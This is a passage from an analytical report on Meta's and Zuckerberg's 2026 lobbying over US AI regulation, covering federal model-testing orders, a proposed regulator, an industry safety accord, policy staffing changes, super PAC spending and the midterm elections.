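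David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had called the president that day to object. Musk and Zuckerberg made similar calls. Sacks had earlier indicated he would not oppose the scheme, but he told Trump that voluntary testing could become a licensing system in practice and that a later administration might make it compulsory. Semafor separately reported that the three men had persuaded the White House to call off the order. Its sources said the campaign worked because it appealed to officials who wanted faster AI development, including some at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office.

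Zuckerberg was therefore one of several people making the same case, and the published accounts give far more detail about what Sacks said than about what Zuckerberg said. The administration was also divided before any of them called. A week earlier, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested that the government might license AI models much as it approves drugs, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had rebuked him on social media. Trump might well have hesitated even without a call from Zuckerberg.

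The victory did not last long. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* recounts that senior aides convinced Trump he could not put off a framework indefinitely, and that he signed a revised order on 2 June. Fortune (2026) reported that there was no signing ceremony. The revised order cut the testing period from 90 days to 30 but otherwise changed little of substance. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order remained voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a release.

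The campaign gained Meta and its allies twelve days and a shorter review. The shorter review has some value because companies may feel unable to refuse a request from national security agencies, even when the law lets them. But the campaign did not stop federal testing altogether. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated the order as a sharp change of course for an administration that had previously concentrated on removing rules.

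Trump was also under pressure from his own supporters to do more. Steve Bannon, his former adviser, and more than 60 other loyalists had signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79 per cent wanted the government to test models before release. An advocacy group's poll deserves some caution, but the Republicans who had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 had shown similar distrust of the industry.

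### Zuckerberg's essay on release delays

The June order left officials to work out how testing would operate. They missed their own 1 August deadline for announcing the details, according to TechCentral.ie. On 3 and 4 August they reviewed a framework with Meta and three of its rivals, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Goryachev's (2026) blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. Two days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller developers resented the secrecy.

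Zuckerberg then put his objections in an essay. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes his warning that any policy that "slows American model releases — even by a month" could endanger American leadership. The month appears to refer to the 30-day review. He wanted "close proactive collaboration" between companies and the government instead of a fixed process and timetable in every case. He also told Axios that he worried more about one entity gaining too much control than about the specific dangers others were discussing.

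His case depends on how much a month's delay matters. If Chinese developers are only weeks behind, as he believes, it could let them release a comparable model first and win users who would otherwise have built on an American one. That concern is strongest for open-weight models. But a company can keep training its next model while the government tests the current one, so a month's wait does not set its research back by a month. Meta also had a commercial reason to object. TechCentral.ie noted that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, and Zuckerberg called in his essay for removing "hurdles" to American open models. Meta had taken essentially the same position under Clegg in 2024, but Zuckerberg was now arguing for it in his own name.

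### The proposed regulator

By then the administration was considering a more ambitious idea, a regulator that would examine advanced AI models for hazards before the public could use them. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for an industry standards body to deal with AI's security risks, and he took the idea to White House staff. The template was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by US brokers and writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

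Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that the administration was considering such a body. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the administration could soon agree on one. Officials drafted an executive order to create the watchdog and presented the plan to Trump, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-August.

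Politico reported on 3 September that Trump and Zuckerberg had discussed the plan by telephone in the week of 17 August. Trump placed the call, according to Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026) and The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). But Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, wrote that Zuckerberg had called Trump. Constantin and Tech Times UK were summarising the same Politico report, so one of them probably misread it. The difference matters a little, because a president who calls a chief executive about a pending policy shows more interest in his opinion than one who takes his call.

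Politico's sources also disagreed about what Zuckerberg said on the call. A senior White House official said he had made his opposition to the regulator clear. Another person familiar with the call said he had not asked Trump to drop the plan, only to make sure that the regulator's appointees shared the administration's light-touch approach. The accounts could both be true, since someone who opposes a regulator but expects it to be created has good reason to argue about who will run it.

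The draft order had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The call may have contributed, but the timing alone is weak evidence that it did. Officials were also considering a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's, as Constantin pointed out, and had not settled on either option. Both would have left much of the work to the companies, so Zuckerberg was arguing over how strict self-regulation should be.

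### The September accord

Zuckerberg soon offered an alternative. At a state dinner for Xi Jinping in late September, he sat next to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and their conversation gave Zuckerberg the idea for an industry pledge, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He discussed it with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped gather support. Five people familiar with the matter confirmed the story to Politico, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had also shaped the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

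Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after a lunch with the executives. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. The signatories accepted four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The text set no penalties or timetable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vance said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

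The accord suited Meta better than the FINRA-style regulator would have. Meta would choose its own auditors, and no outside body could delay a release. But signing committed Meta to more outside scrutiny than it had accepted in its earlier fights. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

The accord has since become somewhat firmer. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. In early December 2026 the June order still provided for voluntary testing, and the accord appeared to have displaced the proposed regulator, at least for now.

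### Who had the access

Zuckerberg is the only person at Meta whom these reports name as taking part in the lobbying. Kahn and Semafor do not mention Powell McCormick or Kaplan in their accounts of the campaign against the May order, and Tech Times UK mentions neither in connection with the August call. Politico's sources credited the accord to Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and the administration. Policy staff normally prepare a chief executive for such conversations and talk to officials beforehand, often without reporters learning of it, so Kaplan's team very probably did some of the work. Powell McCormick may also have helped, since she knew many people in Trump's circle. How much either of them contributed is unknown.

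Other technology leaders had similar access without hiring Powell McCormick. Musk and Sacks got through to Trump on the same day as Zuckerberg, and Hassabis persuaded officials to take up the idea of a regulator. Semafor reported in May that the White House had cleared OpenAI to seek AI regulation in the states, despite Trump's order against state laws the previous December. Trump evidently listened to the heads of the largest AI companies whether or not they employed his former aides. Zuckerberg had also been courting him since 2024, more than a year before Powell McCormick became president of Meta. He would very likely have made the same calls without her, and the June order and the September accord would probably have looked much the same.

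## Kaplan's planned departure, the 2026 elections and Meta's new policy team

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, Meta disclosed that Kaplan would leave in 2027. He would stay until then while colleagues took over his work, according to Allen (2026), in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief*. Powell McCormick would add external affairs to her duties as president and vice chairman, and C.J. Mahoney, the chief legal officer, would take on some responsibility for policy. Some reporters linked the change to forecasts of large Democratic gains, although Powell McCormick and Mahoney had both worked for Trump.

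### Verdicts on Kaplan

Zuckerberg told Allen that Kaplan had worked on "virtually every tough issue Meta has faced" for more than 15 years, and called him a strong advocate for the company's policies and a friend. Kaplan built Meta's US policy team from scratch. Allen also credits him with protecting personalised advertising from regulators around the world and helping build ties to the incoming Trump administration. Newton (2026) was more critical in *Joel Kaplan leaves Meta*, writing that Kaplan had long been a voice for Republicans inside the company and had played a leading role in pushing it to the right.

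Kaplan's admirers and critics may partly be describing the same conduct. His associates told Allen that he had pressed Meta to apply Zuckerberg's free-expression principles consistently, even when that was unpopular. The looser moderation rules of January 2025 fit that description and Newton's equally well. But none of the achievements Allen lists concerns AI policy, and most of Meta's AI positions under Kaplan either continued Clegg's or matched those of its rivals. Kaplan's departure alone is therefore a weak reason to expect new AI positions.

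Hoffman (2026), in *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections*, connected the timing to the expected Democratic wave and the scrutiny of technology companies that might follow. Kaplan's own promotion in 2025 is a precedent, since Meta replaced a critic of Trump's allies with a Republican. But in 2026 it divided his duties between two former Trump officials, who would probably not have been the choice of a company mainly trying to please Democrats. Kaplan may also be leaving because he has spent fifteen years at Meta, and he will still be there when the new Congress meets in January.

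### How bipartisan is the new team?

Mahoney became chief legal officer in January 2026, after serving as a general counsel at Microsoft. As deputy US trade representative in Trump's first term, he played a large part in renegotiating the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, according to Rudl (2026) in *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta*. That experience could be useful if Meta keeps treating European regulation as a trade dispute, as Kaplan did. Mahoney has also dealt successfully with Democrats. In August he led Meta's settlement with 52 attorneys general from both parties over teenagers' safety on social media.

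Two days before the elections, Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta hires bipartisan political team*, relayed an Axios report that Meta had brought in several executives with ties to each party. The people whom Allen and Rudl name have these backgrounds:

| Person | Post at Meta in late 2026 | Political background |
|---|---|---|
| Dina Powell McCormick | President and vice chairman, adding external affairs | Bush and Trump administrations |
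| C.J. Mahoney | Chief legal officer, adding policy duties | Trump administration |
| Tucker Bounds | Global head of communications and public affairs | Spokesman for Senator John McCain, a Republican |
| Brian Rice | Head of US government affairs | Aide to John Kerry, a Democrat |
| Michael Hacker | Vice president, compute initiatives | Adviser to Representative James Clyburn, a Democrat |
| Josh Raffel | Vice president, compute initiatives | Trump White House |
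| Patrick Trueman | US lobbying office | Trump campaign |

Rudl stresses that Meta is becoming only "a little" more bipartisan, and the ranking of the posts supports him. Republicans hold the three most senior jobs in the table, and the two executives taking over parts of Kaplan's work both served Trump. The top of Meta's policy operation is arguably less politically mixed than in 2024, when Clegg, a British liberal, was in charge and Kaplan was his deputy.

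The case for calling the team bipartisan is stronger one level below the top. Powell McCormick spends most of her time at Meta's headquarters in California, where she co-leads Meta Compute, so Rice will presumably handle much of the daily contact with Congress. Meta promoted him earlier in 2026, before Kaplan's departure became public. Bounds had been at Meta for more than a dozen years when the company gave him his current post in September, and his former employer, McCain, was one of Trump's best-known Republican critics.

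Hacker, who came from TikTok, and Raffel both work on computing infrastructure. Appointing a Democrat and a Republican makes sense because Meta needs permits and power supplies from officials of either party. The appointments also suggest that Meta considers data centres at least as pressing a political problem as the rules for AI models.

Hiring Democrats does not necessarily change the policies Meta seeks. Rice himself spoke for the company in 2025 when it set up a super PAC to elect state legislators friendly to the technology industry.

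### Meta's super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Meta began funding such groups in 2025, after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. With no federal law to override state laws, Meta had a strong reason to influence who wrote them.

Meta names four organisations through which it supports state candidates: American Technology Excellence Project, Mobilising Economic Transformation Across California, Forge the Future Project and Making our Tomorrow. The company's head of global policy oversees its political spending, and a board committee of independent directors supervises its contributions policy. White does not sit on that committee. Meta says the personal politics of its executives and directors do not influence its contributions.

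The American Technology Excellence Project was the second of the four groups that Meta unveiled, according to Quartz (2025). Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, leads it, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, helps manage it. Zuckerberg had hired Baker before the 2024 election to improve his own relations with Republican officials. Baker said the group wanted state legislators who would "champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries". This brought to state capitals the argument about competition with China that Meta had been making in Washington.

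Meta put $45 million into Baker's group and $20 million into the Californian one, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), an article based on New York Times reporting. Those sums account for all $65 million Meta committed, so the other two groups presumably received their money through one of these two. The $65 million was Meta's largest investment in elections so far.

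The groups supported both Democrats and Republicans in primaries, especially in states that were considering AI laws or data centre moratoriums. In California, Meta's group spent about $1.2 million to support Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. California's governor can greatly affect AI companies, as Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had shown. Backing both parties is also practical in state politics, because many seats are safe for one party and the primary decides who holds them.

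Meta's separate federal PAC, which donates directly to candidates for Congress, gave $663,200 to sitting members between 2021 and 2026, with 46 per cent going to Democrats and 52 per cent to Republicans, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*. The total is about one per cent of what Meta committed to the super PACs.

Baker's group refunded Meta $22 million in July and August 2026, and the Californian group refunded $3 million in August, which left $40 million of Meta's super PAC money in place. A spokesperson would say only that the refunds were part of "adjustments" when speaking to The New York Times.

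Other AI donors were also retreating. Leading the Future, the industry's largest super PAC network, had planned to spend $100 million on candidates who wanted the federal government to block state AI rules, according to *The tech battles won't slow down in 2026* (Areas Munhoz and Brody, 2025). A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation, and its donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. By late October only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

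The same worry may explain Meta's refunds, but they may also reflect timing, since a group that works mainly through state primaries needs less money once most of them are over.

Meta's $65 million was a large sum even by the standards of the AI industry's political spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that other AI developers and a few prominent individuals gave more than $180 million to political groups before the elections. One of these donors was Marc Andreessen, a Meta director whose venture capital firm helped to found Leading the Future. He was therefore helping to finance a larger campaign for preemption, separate from Meta's own groups.

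### The midterm results

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Friedman (2026) reported the next morning, in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, that they had taken at least seven Senate seats from Republicans and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats. They also won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada. Meta has data centres in the first four states.

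*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but it had spent the year campaigning against those efforts and had an interest in describing the results that way. In an election this bad for Republicans, many of these candidates would have lost whether or not the industry had funded them.

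These defeats also don't show how well Meta's own groups did. Those groups had concentrated on state politics and supported both parties, and their record in the general election remains unclear. But if Meta hoped for state governments that would welcome data centres and not regulate AI, the wider results were discouraging.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to data centres helped shape important races. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. A Nebraska advertisement attacked Senator Pete Ricketts for supporting tax giveaways to Meta and Zuckerberg. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep attacking them.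 Its count is good evidence that Democratic campaigns expected the message to work, but weaker evidence that it did, because Trump's unpopularity could account for much of the result. In a survey published shortly before the vote, 61 per cent of Americans disapproved of his performance.

Ballot measures are a clearer test of public opinion on data centres, because voters didn't have to choose between parties. Measures directed in various ways against data centres were on ballots in many states, and nearly all of them passed, according to Rudl. These results may hurt Meta more than the loss of a friendly Congress, because neither Trump nor his former aides can overrule a local vote. Meta has tried to win over local communities with a campaign called "The Future Is for Everyone", which promises them a share of the benefits.

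### Meta and the new Congress

By 3 December, The Wall Street Journal's *She Brought Meta and Trump Together* (2026) had credited Powell McCormick with helping Zuckerberg win Trump's favour and noted that Meta now faced a Congress wary of AI. This is a larger role than accounts of Meta's lobbying gave her earlier in the year, although Zuckerberg had begun courting Trump months before she joined the board.

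Her ties to Trump will remain somewhat useful. He is president until January 2029 and can veto bills. Based on election-night figures, Democrats will have about 54 votes in the Senate and 258 in the House, well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. They will also lack the 60 Senate votes that most bills require. A strict federal AI law that Trump opposed would therefore need many Republican supporters.

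But the White House cannot give Meta the law it most wants, because only Congress can firmly override state AI laws. Republicans failed to do so even when they controlled both chambers. Areas Munhoz and Brody reported that House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill after the Senate vote of July 2025, but that Steve Scalise, the majority leader, eventually conceded defeat. Democrats might accept preemption in exchange for substantial federal rules, but Meta has spent two years trying to avoid such rules.

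Democrats will also chair the committees, which can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's consent. According to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026), AI executives had been preparing for this since at least early October. Meta's dealings with Trump, including the $5 million it gave towards his White House ballroom, are an obvious subject for hearings. Powell McCormick's husband will be in the Senate minority.

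Incoming Democratic leaders do not appear to have announced any inquiry or bill aimed specifically at Meta's AI work. The talk of subpoenas comes largely from outside Congress. In *Meta's Got Questions to Answer*, the columnist Rubin (2026) predicted that Democrats would demand answers after January 2027 about the suspension of an account belonging to the No Kings Coalition, a group of anti-Trump protesters. The dispute concerns content moderation, but it shows how anger at Meta over Trump could bring the company before committees that also deal with AI.

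Some pressure on Meta already comes from both parties. On 5 November, the company indefinitely delayed new commercial terms (Tameez, 2026, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*). The terms covered scraping data for AI, and senators from both parties had opposed them, according to Prior (2026, *Bipartisan Pressure, Legal Challenges Across Three Countries Force Meta*). Meta said it was pausing to "engage with stakeholders". The delay came two days after the elections, but Meta also faced legal challenges in three countries, so it might have backed down even if Republicans had kept Congress.
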